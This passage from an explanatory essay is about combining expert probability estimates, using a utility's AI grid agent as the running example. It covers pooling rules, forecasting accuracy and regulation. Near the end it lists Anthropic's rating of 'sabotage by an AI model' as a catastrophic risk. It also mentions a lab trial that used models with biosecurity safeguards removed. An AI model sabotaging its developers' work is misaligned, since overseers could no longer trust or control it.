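Suppose that in the first month the agent opens a wrong switch during a storm and the operators catch it. All five experts agree that this is ten times as likely in a year that will include the outage as in a year that won't, so each should multiply the odds of an outage by ten. The utility could update its pooled estimate in the same way, or ask the experts to update and then pool their new answers:

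| Rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 22.0% | 17.1% |
| Logarithmic pool | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Logarithmic pool, log-odds × 1.5 | 1.3% | 3.9% |

A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if, when everyone agrees on how strong the new evidence is, updating the experts' probabilities and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. The logarithmic pool has this property as long as the weights add up to 1. Evidence that multiplies the odds by ten adds the same amount to every expert's log-odds, and therefore to their weighted average. Extremizing with a fixed starting point breaks the property. For example, an extremizing factor of 1.5 counts the new evidence one and a half times if the experts update before pooling.

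With the linear pool, the order matters because the wrong switch is evidence about the experts as well as the agent. The 10% expert thought such trouble more likely than the others did, so pooling before updating shifts weight towards that expert, whereas updating first leaves the weights equal. A board that uses the linear pool because it doesn't know which expert is right should therefore pool first. With any rule that depends on the order, the board should choose the order in advance so that nobody can pick the result they prefer.

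### Adding more experts

It might seem that the utility could settle the matter by asking fifty experts instead of five. This works only if their errors are mostly unrelated. Take an expert's error to be the gap between their log-odds and the log-odds that a careful person with all the available evidence would give. If each expert's error has variance *σ*² and any two experts' errors have correlation *ρ*, the average of *n* experts has an error variance of

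*σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*.

As *n* grows, this approaches *ρσ*² and goes no lower. A panel of *n* experts is therefore worth only *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) experts with unrelated errors:

| Correlation | Worth of 5 experts | Worth of 272 experts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 272 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.99 | 2 |

If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, a panel of 272 provides slightly less information than two people whose errors are unrelated. Experts who trained in the same field, read the same papers and saw the same vendor's demonstration could well have correlated errors. The utility would probably gain more from adding one control-room operator who has never met the AI researchers than from adding a dozen more AI researchers.

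Shared errors also don't show up as disagreement, because they move every answer the same way. If the errors in the utility's five answers were independent, the spread of the answers would suggest that the logarithmic pool is typically off by a factor of about two. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the same spread would imply a typical error of more than a factor of five. The five answers alone aren't enough to tell how correlated the errors are.

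### Volcanoes at Yucca Mountain

Engineers have pooled expert probabilities for a unique case before. In the 1990s, the US Department of Energy wanted to know how likely rising magma was to cut through its proposed nuclear waste repository under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. There was only one such site, and nearby volcanoes erupt too rarely for anyone to estimate the probability by waiting and counting eruptions.

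*Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Coppersmith and Perman, 1996) describes the process, which took about 18 months. The organisers considered more than 70 nominees and invited 17, of whom ten accepted. These earth scientists attended four workshops and two field trips to nearby volcanoes, where they heard from researchers with competing theories. The organisers asked them to weigh all the theories rather than defend their own. The organisers then interviewed each expert for two days, calculated the results, and let the experts challenge each other and revise their answers.

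Each expert built a logic tree, which resembles an event tree except that its branches are competing assumptions, such as whether to count eruptions from the past one million years or the past five. The expert gave each branch a weight. For every path through the tree, analysts divided the region into one-kilometre squares, multiplied the rate of volcanic events in each square by the chance that magma from there would reach the repository, and added up the results. Each path gave its own yearly rate, so each expert's tree produced a range of possible rates.

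The ten experts' mean estimates ranged from 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ to 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ a year, a factor of about twenty. The organisers weighted the experts equally, and Coppersmith and Perman report a pooled mean of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ a year (about one in 67 million), with a 90% interval from 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 4.9 × 10⁻⁸. Most of the variance came from each expert's own uncertainty, largely because there had been so few eruptions to count, and only about a third came from differences between experts.

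The choice between averages would have mattered less here than it does for the utility, because the geometric mean of the ten experts' means is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, not far below the pooled mean. Extremizing the geometric mean by multiplying its log-odds by 1.5 would give about one in a trillion, nearly ten thousand times lower. However, the organisers had deliberately given all ten experts the same data, so there was little reason to extremize.

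Coppersmith and Perman planned from the start to use equal weights, but did not treat them as a default. They list problems that would have made equal weights inappropriate, such as unequal access to data, experts who refuse to consider other views, and an extreme view that takes up too much of a small panel. The utility may have that last problem. If only one qualified person in fifty would say 10%, a panel of five that includes one such person gives that view ten times its proper weight. Reducing the weight from 20% to 2% lowers the linear pool to about 1.1%, though the rare view may be the right one.

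To see how much the result depended on the choice of experts, the organisers drew a thousand imaginary panels at random from the ten. The results were similar enough that Coppersmith and Perman would not expect a repeat of the study to give a significantly different answer. But this could not test the effect of changing the data that all the experts shared. In 1999, an aerial magnetic survey suggested that there might be more buried volcanoes than the panel had assumed. *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation* (2008) describes a new elicitation begun in 2004. After further surveys and drilling, its 90% interval ran from about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁷, and the upper end was twice as high as before. The mean rose only slightly, so the first estimate held up rather well, although no eruption record will ever be long enough to show whether either estimate was right.

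### A number no expert believes

None of the utility's five experts gave an estimate of 2.74%. Four think that is too high, and the fifth thinks it is far too low. Averaging can produce a number that everyone on a panel would reject. For example, if half the panel is sure the agent is safe and says 0.1%, while the other half is sure it has a serious fault and says 20%, the average is about 10%, which fits neither theory.

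The usual reply is that a pool isn't meant to report anyone's opinion. It is the credence of a board that doesn't know whom to trust. If the board thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to have the right model, the laws of probability require it to put the outage at

0.2 × (0.2% + 0.5% + 1% + 2% + 10%) = 2.74%.

This is a good reply, but it makes the board responsible for the weights. It would be false for the board to report that the experts say 2.74%. The board would have to say that it gave the experts equal weight and explain why.

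An expert can also consider a number quite possible without giving it as a best estimate. At Yucca Mountain, the pooled mean matched none of the ten experts' means, but it lay inside nine of their 90% ranges. The utility asked only for single probabilities, so it can't tell whether its experts would find 2.74% reasonable or absurd. It could find out by asking each expert for a range.

The objection is correct that the pool hides disagreement the board needs to know about. If all five experts had said 2.74% because they had the same model, the board would reject the agent, and finding out whose model was right would be pointless. With the experts' actual answers, the board would still reject the agent at the pooled 2.74%, but it would approve it if it learned that one of the three lowest answers was right. With equal weights on the experts, learning which one is right is worth about $430,000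 on average, so the board could justify spending up to that amount on a test to settle the question before making a decision based on the pool.

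## How accurate expert panels have been

Before paying for such a test, the board can look at how well experts have done on earlier questions. Checking an expert's calibration takes many forecasts, because an outage at the utility would be compatible with a single forecast of 0.2%, 10% or anything in between. If an expert has given a 10% chance to each of 200 events and 21 of them happened, the board has some reason to take that expert's next 10% at face value, provided the new question resembles the earlier ones.

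A record of this kind requires people to forecast in numbers, because an expert who says only that an outage is "possible" can never turn out to be wrong. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* cites research in which people put a number on the word "possible", and the middle half of their answers could span up to 43 percentage points.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who predicts, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The election record is no reason to believe this prediction, because the two subjects have too little in common. Relying on a forecaster's record therefore requires judging which past questions resemble the new one, which is the reference class problem again.

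The utility's experts may have good records on different subjects. Suppose the one who said 0.2% has forecast hundreds of equipment failures on power networks, while the one who said 10% has forecast what new AI models will be able to do. Neither record covers an AI agent in charge of a power network. Small probabilities are also hard to check against a record. If an expert has given 1% to 40 events and none of them happened, the record looks good, but there would be a 13% chance of seeing none even if such events happened 5% of the time.

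Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no track record can support a probability of human extinction from AI. When they republished the essay in October 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they added that their argument doesn't apply to forecasting in general. Storms black out networks every winter, so the utility's outage is a much more familiar kind of event than extinction. How far the experts' skill extends to such an outage is partly an empirical question, and a few recent studies provide evidence.

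### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

The closest test so far comes from biology. In mid-2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial to test whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants had eight weeks, all the materials and very little instruction. They had to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus by inserting DNA into human cells. One group could use only the internet. The other could also use several language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

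Before the results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, asked 77 people what share of each group would complete all three tasks. Thirty were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, report the medians:

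| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Most people expected far too much from the AI, and the overall median forecast for novices who had it was five times their actual success rate of 5.2%. Chance doesn't explain an error that large, even in a small trial. About four of these novices succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 1% to 13%, and even the superforecasters' 16% is above that range.

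The superforecasters did better mainly because they recognised how hard the tasks were. Their two medians are eight points apart and the virologists' are ten points apart, so both groups misjudged how much AI would help by about the same amount. Perhaps the virologists had forgotten what being a beginner was like, though nothing in the survey establishes that.

The differences between the groups are also noisy. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, and the superforecasters with the two expert groups, and found no difference significant at the usual 5% level. The closest to significance was the virologists' higher forecast for novices with AI (*p* = 0.065). When they resampled the forecasters at random, the superforecasters had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples. Parry and colleagues call this ordering robust, which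 seems too strong if it failed in close to a quarter of the samples. The ordering also comes from a single trial, so it is weak evidence about which profession a utility should consult.

The forecasters also estimated the probability that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The estimate from the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

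Correcting a fivefold error about novices in a laboratory lowered the forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk by only a third, from 0.3% to 0.2%. That may be reasonable, because many other things have to happen before a novice's success in the laboratory leads to an epidemic. The forecasters did treat such trials as relevant, since their median rose to 0.7% when they imagined a future trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did. But nobody can check whether 0.3% or 0.2% was the better estimate, even if 2028 passes without an outbreak.

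The forecasters' answers also moved closer together in the second survey. By then they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so some of this agreement may be the kind that Delphi panels reach without learning anything about the subject.

### A threshold that AI had already passed

An earlier survey shows how quickly an expert estimate can go out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports 2025 estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters of the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

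*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports in its abstract that the median respondent expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. When the researchers ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025.

If someone gives an epidemic a 1.5% chance under some condition and then learns that the condition holds, they should raise their estimate to 1.5% unless they have also learned something else. The panel for the laboratory trial gave only 0.3% for a similar, slightly broader event in the same year, even though o3 had passed the test by then. The two panels were separate surveys, so this doesn't show that any one person was inconsistent. But at the end of 2025, someone looking for "the experts' estimate" could have cited a serious study for either 0.3% or 1.5%.

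The laboratory trial gives one reason to doubt the higher figure. A model that answers virology questions as well as virologists do may still be little help to a novice in the lab. The experts in the earlier survey had to guess how much a test score matters in practice, which was probably harder than forecasting the score.

In the same survey, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also kept the most advanced models closed and protected them against misuse, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. These estimates imply that the measures would remove about two-thirds of the risk. No one has tested that figure either, and a regulator might well rely on it more than on the estimates of total risk.

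### Forecasts of AI progress

Most forecasters have underestimated what AI systems would be able to do. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored about 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Some of the misses were large. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had expected faster AI progress than most, but gave this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Todd also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of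 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

Some forecasts about AI have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But on Cybench, the hacking benchmark that SaferAI uses in its risk models, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now.

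The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 169 specialists and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament on AI and other subjects, and the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and the specialists gave 24.6%. But both groups expected too much from clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50.

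Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, describes a disagreement among forecasting researchers about why forecasts of AI went wrong. Some point to the method good forecasters usually follow, which is to start from a historical rate and adjust it slightly. That may work badly in a field where simply trusting a theory, such as the idea that more computing power reliably improves AI, would have worked better. Other researchers see no special problem. The capabilities of AI systems tend to rise together, so a forecaster who misjudged the general pace would miss on every benchmark at once. On that view, a dozen misses might be little more informative than one, and the same applies to hits.

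The utility can't correct its panel's estimates by assuming that experts always underestimate AI. If the agent is more capable than they expect, it may make fewer switching errors, or the operators may trust it and stop watching it. Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help people in the laboratory trial in the same year that most of them underestimated its test scores.

### Testing Cooke's weights

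Roger Cooke's method weights experts by how well they answer seed questions, and it has the longest record of any method for scoring expert panels. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) collects 49 professional studies in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions on subjects such as food poisoning, ice sheets and volcanoes.

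Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies done by March 2015 were statistically accurate. Most gave ranges that missed the truth more often than chance would explain. This is a reason to combine experts' estimates, and possibly to ignore some experts.

Testing whether the weights help requires questions that weren't used to set them. The questions a study is meant to answer would be ideal, but Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, say that the answers to those questions rarely become available. Cooke and colleagues therefore split the seed questions. If there are ten, they set the weights using eight, score the weighted panel on the other two, and repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight.

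The performance-weighted panel beat the equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result this lopsided would be about one in five million. The performance-weighted panels won by giving narrower ranges. Their average calibration score was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54 for the equally weighted panels, where a perfectly calibrated panel would average 0.5.

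This comparison uses Cooke's own scoring rule, which gives his method some advantage. A separate check is how close the panel's central estimate comes to the truth. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The experts' central estimates averaged 533, but when Cooke and colleagues combined the experts' full probability distributions, the middle of the combined distribution was close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across 570 questions, combining the full distributions with equal weights reduced the typical error by a factor of 1.46 compared with averaging central estimates. Performance weights raised this factor to 1.65, but those weights were set and tested on the same questions.

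Some experts also seem to be consistently better than others. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, which should make no difference if the better experts were just lucky. Luck alone had at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing the difference they found between the real panels and the shuffled ones.

That is good evidence for weighting experts on questions that ask for quantities, as the seed questions do. The utility could use this weighting with some confidence to estimate repair times or the number of switching errors. The evidence is much weaker for a rare yes-or-no harm, because an expert can give excellent 90% ranges for salmonella counts without being able to tell a 0.2% chance from a 2% chance. The answers to seed questions can also depend on one another. If a single bad winter determines the answers to five of them, an expert who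 misjudged that winter will fail all five. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for such dependence.

### Simulated experts

Language models can now simulate the panel, as they did for eight of SaferAI's nine cyberattack scenarios. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested panels of five simulated experts, each with a different professional background.

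Nobody knows the true probability of a novel cyberattack, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the panel on a related question with known answers. They gave it the success rates of various AI agents on a hacking benchmark and asked it to estimate the rate of an agent they had left out. Estimates from the two leading models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the actual results on three benchmarks. Their average error was about five percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. Estimates from Llama-4 Maverick, an open model, had a correlation of only 0.74 on one benchmark.

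The panels were using what they knew about the agents. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation on two of the three benchmarks became slightly negative.

The simulated experts were much worse at stating their own uncertainty. Each gave a range of plausible values, and the ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as confidence intervals, since the experts did not attach a fixed probability to them. Still, a board that saw a range of 1% to 3% would probably assume it contained the true value.

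Discussion made simulated experts running on the same model even more alike. The average difference between professions fell from 2.4 points to 0.5, while the same profession running on different models still differed by 4.4 points. Five simulated experts built on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and a board that wants an independent estimate should get it from a different model.

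Lorenz and Fritz also compared simulated panels with human ones. In an earlier study, two human panels estimated how likely attackers were to succeed in developing malware with AI help, and their estimates differed by an average of 16.6 points. The panel simulated with GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one of them. On sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming, however, both simulated panels gave medians of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120.

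The simulated experts disagreed with the human ones about the size of ransom payments because the question was ambiguous, and most of the simulated experts had averaged in the victims who paid nothing. Lorenz and Fritz found this by reading the written reasons. After they reworded the question and ran the panel again, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human ones. A utility could likewise use simulated experts to find flaws in its definition of the outage before it pays for human experts.

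The correlations don't apply to the utility's estimate. An average error of five percentage points is good when success rates range widely between 0% and 100%, but it is more than twice the 2% at which the board would change its mind. Newer systems are better forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several have probably caught up with the best humans on a standard set of questions. Those questions are mostly about what will happen, but the utility needs to estimate what the agent will cause.

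According to Astral Codex Ten, AI forecasters did significantly worse on questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?" when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Questions about cause and effect are harder to score because history happens only once. The institute's researchers now use Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times. They can then compare a forecaster's probability with how often the outcome occurred, which isn't possible with the utility's single year.

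### Forecasts of rare events

The 2022 tournament also provides some of the best evidence on the accuracy of low-probability forecasts. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast, but the Forecasting Research Institute found only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

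A forecasting rule that ignores rare events will score well until one occurs. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives the example of a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic each year. Under the Brier score, someone who correctly says 2% does 0.0004 worse than someone who says 0% in every year without a pandemic, but 0.0396 better in a year with one. One pandemic makes up for 99 quiet years, so the person who says 2% scores better in the long run. But there is a 36% chance of no pandemic in fifty years, and the person who says 0% would then be ahead for an entire career.

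People are also unreliable at judging very small probabilities. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the tournament organisers' description of their plans, notes that people in most situations underweight very unlikely events or treat their probability as zero. Such careless answers cause the largest errors in a logarithmic pool.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about the opposite error, a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, they calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to identify the better forecaster reliably with the logarithmic scoring rule, and a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect such a habit.

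The example makes the two forecasters harder to tell apart than necessary. They answer different questions, so luck on the everyday questions outweighs the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule, even with only one question in a hundred about a rare event. If every question were about an event with a true probability of 0.1%, a few hundred would be enough to distinguish the forecaster who said 0.1% from the one who said 1%. That is still a lot, but an institute could ask that many questions about industrial accidents or equipment failures.

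They also argue that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters towards high estimates, because the logarithmic rule's penalty for a 0% forecast is unlimited if the event happens. This isn't quite a bias, because an expert who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected score by forecasting about 0.5%, the average of the two, which is also the right credence. On a logarithmic scale, that forecast is near the top of the expert's range because the higher figure accounts for most of the expected harm.

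Some evidence suggests that expertise can help in forecasting slow, unlikely events. *Long range subjective probability* examines forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists did better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on the subjects where expertise gave no advantage. An engineer's knowledge of power networks might help in forecasting an outage caused by an AI agent, but no one can tell in advance whether it will.

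Forecasters' accuracy on ordinary questions also doesn't show whom to believe about extreme ones. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk. The most accurate forecasters were about as divided as the rest, so a board that kept only the best forecasters might still have the same disagreement.

More recent forecasts are closer to the utility's subject. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a mid-2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure were among the causes that forecasters most often expected. The experts gave only a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. That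 implies a probability of roughly 16% by then, so several years without such an event would be only weak evidence against their forecast.

### What harmless deployments add

The same arithmetic applies to deployments. Suppose one expert thinks a kind of deployment has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm and another thinks it has a 1% chance. If the next deployment is harmless, the first expert had given that result a probability of 99.9% and the second 99%. The odds in favour of the first expert therefore rise by a factor of

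0.999 / 0.99 ≈ 1.009,

which is less than 1%. For the odds to shift by a factor of ten, the number of harmless deployments has to be

ln 10 / ln(0.999 / 0.99) ≈ 254.

If the true risk per deployment were 1%, there would be an 8% chance of getting through 254 deployments without harm, compared with 78% if it were 0.1%. A run of 254 harmless deployments therefore shifts the odds toward 0.1% by a factor of about ten. A single harmful deployment shifts them back toward 1% by the same factor, which cancels that evidence.

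The number depends mostly on how far apart the two probabilities are in percentage points, so it grows quickly as both get smaller:

| Two estimates of the risk | Harmless deployments needed to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|
| 0.2% and 10% | 22 |
| 0.2% and 2% | 127 |
| 1% and 2.74% | 130 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 254 |
| 0.2% and 0.5% | 765 |
| 0.01% and 0.1% | 2,557 |

A couple of dozen years without harm at comparable utilities could discredit the estimate of the utility's most worried expert. It would take far longer to choose between the panel's median of 1%, at which the board should approve the agent, and its linear pool of 2.74%, at which it should not. All these figures assume that deployments are independent and the agent stays the same, so 130 utilities running one version through one mild winter would provide much less evidence than 130 independent deployments.

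Evidence about the separate steps accumulates much faster because those steps happen often. In the utility's event tree, the operators fail to reverse 20% of the agent's errors, but a shared cause such as iced-up sensors might raise that to 50%. Each error they reverse in a realistic drill multiplies the odds that the failure rate is 20% rather than 50% by 1.6, so five in a row raise those odds more than tenfold.

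The board could therefore ask its five experts to forecast the results of the drills and the number of dangerous errors the agent will make in simulated storms. Within a few weeks, it would have scores for all five on questions much closer to its own than elections or salmonella counts. An expert who did well would deserve more weight on those steps, but could still be wrong about a path to an outage that the drills didn't include.

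## What decisions the estimate can support

The drills could show the board which experts to trust on particular steps, but its evidence about the outage as a whole would still be five opinions. Whether those are enough depends on what the board wants to use them for, such as ranking the outage against other risks, choosing a safeguard, setting money aside, or satisfying a regulator that the risk is below a fixed limit.

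### Ranking risks

Many errors that would make risk estimates badly wrong don't change how the risks rank. For example, if the experts put every risk at a third of its true value, the order is still right.

The ranking of two risks can depend on the pooling rule when experts disagree about one risk much more than the other. Suppose the same five experts also estimate the chance that the agent leaks customers' billing records, which would cost as much as the outage, and give 1%, 1%, 1.5%, 2% and 2%. The outage ranks first under the linear pool (2.74% against 1.5%), but the leak ranks first under the median (1.5% against 1%) and the logarithmic pool (1.43% against 1.17%). All three rules would rank the outage first if every expert had rated it more likely than the leak, so the board can check for that before debating which rule to use.

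### Choosing a safeguard

Better alarms, which halve the risk, are an easy case if every expert accepts that they do. The four pooled estimates of the outage, with and without the alarms, are:

| Rule | Without alarms | With alarms | Reduction in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 0.5% | $250,000 |
| Linear pool | 2.74% | 1.37% | $685,000 |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.17% | 0.58% | $295,000 |
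| Logarithmic pool, log-odds × 1.5 | 0.13% | 0.04% | $42,000 |

The alarms are worth having under all four rules if they are free. At the earlier price of $200,000, they are worth buying under the first three rules but not under the extremized pool, so even this choice depends a little on the absolute level of risk.

The alarms also make the choice of rule matter less. Without them, the board should reject the agent only under the linear pool. With them, the $1 million saving exceeds the price of the alarms plus the remaining expected loss by $115,000, so the board should approve the agent under every rule. It only has to decide whether to buy the alarms, and a mistake there would cost much less than a mistake about the agent.

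The comparison is less reliable when experts disagree about what a safeguard does. Suppose the alarms would halve only the credence of the expert who gave 10%, while a cap on the agent's switching rate would halve the other four credences and leave the 10% unchanged. The alarms give the lower estimate under linear pooling (1.74% against 2.37%), but the cap does under logarithmic pooling (0.67% against 1.01%). The board would then have to find out why the experts disagree, which the pooled estimates can't show.

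### Setting a price or a reserve

To break even, an insurer that covers the full $50 million has to charge at least the expected loss, which is $500,000 if it uses the median and $1.37 million if it uses the linear pool. The utility would not buy the policy at the higher price, because the agent saves it only $1 million.

Competition makes the price of insurance an unreliable measure of the risk. If five insurers each consulted a different member of the panel, the utility would buy from the one whose expert gave the lowest estimate, 0.2%, for a little over $100,000. It would do so whether that expert was the best informed of the five or the most careless.

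A reserve has to cover a bad year as well as an average one. The EU's Solvency II rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If an insurer's only policies cover 200 utilities, each with a 1% risk of an outage, and the outages are independent, $300 million is enough, because there will be six or fewer outages in more than 99.5% of years. If the 1% is instead the chance of a single fault that blacks out all 200 networks, the insurer needs $10 billion, because a 1-in-100 event is more likely than the 1-in-200 threshold. If the insurer used the extremized estimate of 0.13% for the shared fault, it would not have to hold any capital against it, because 0.13% is below that threshold.

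The panel's estimate can help an insurer set a price, as long as the insurer adds a margin and has enough unrelated policies for pricing errors to average out. To set its reserve, the insurer also has to ask whether the experts are worried about local accidents or a shared fault.

### Passing a 1% limit

Suppose a regulator allows the agent to run only if the probability of the outage is below 1%. The linear and logarithmic pools fail, at 2.74% and 1.17%. The extremized pool passes easily. The median is exactly 1%, so it fails, but it would pass under a limit of "no more than 1%". With the better alarms, every rule passes except the linear pool.

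A limit of this kind means little until the regulator also fixes the pooling rule, because the same answers can pass the agent under one rule and fail it under another. Under the linear pool, the agent fails if even one of five experts says more than 5%, whatever the others say, while under the logarithmic pool it still passes when four experts say 0.2% and the fifth says 85%. A regulator who wants one worried expert to be able to fail the agent should choose the linear pool before anyone has seen the answers.

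Structural engineers can use numerical limits because they can calibrate them against a long history of accepted designs. There is no similar set of accepted AI deployments that panels have assessed by a standard method, so the utility can't calibrate its 1% limit the same way.

The estimate can still support a decision when it is far from the limit. If all five experts had said 0.01%, or all five had said 20%, these four rules would have led to the same decision.

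### What the law asks for

The 1% limit is invented, and none of the main legal texts on AI risk contains one like it. The EU AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. It requires providers of high-risk systems to estimate and evaluate foreseeable risks and to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it doesn't specify an acceptable probability or require a numerical estimate.

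The high-risk category includes safety components in the supply of electricity, so it may cover the utility's agent. Providers of such systems must also test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. The vendor might set a threshold of one dangerous error in 20 simulated storms, but that threshold would apply to a test, not to the chance of a day-long outage.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, agree to estimate the probability and severity of systemic risks, which are roughly the large-scale harms that such models could cause. The estimates may be in numbers or words. The Code's examples include a score such as "moderate" and a matrix that pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact.

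California's SB 53, also from 2025, sets numerical thresholds only for severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers have to publish how they assess such risks and summarise the results, but the law sets no probability above which a risk counts as "material". It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, but it would be hard to prove that a developer's description of a risk as "very low" was false.

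A developer can therefore comply with all three texts without publishing the probability of any harm.

### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several assessments of the catastrophic risk from its own systems. They cover the company's activities as a whole, including its internal use of models, so they are much broader than an estimate for one deployment. Like such an estimate, though, they concern harms without a track record and rely heavily on expert judgement.

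In a pilot assessment, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk of a model's misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe as very low but "not fully negligible". The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated four risks in similar terms:

| Risk | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
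| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The ratings come without probabilities. Anthropic wrote that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood for automated research. It also used "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and left SB 53's definition to separate documents. The one phrase it quantified was "very large increase". Sabotage is a priority if it could cause a very large increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, such as an increase of 50%. A 50% increase could mean a rise from 0.02% to 0.03% or from 10% to 15%.

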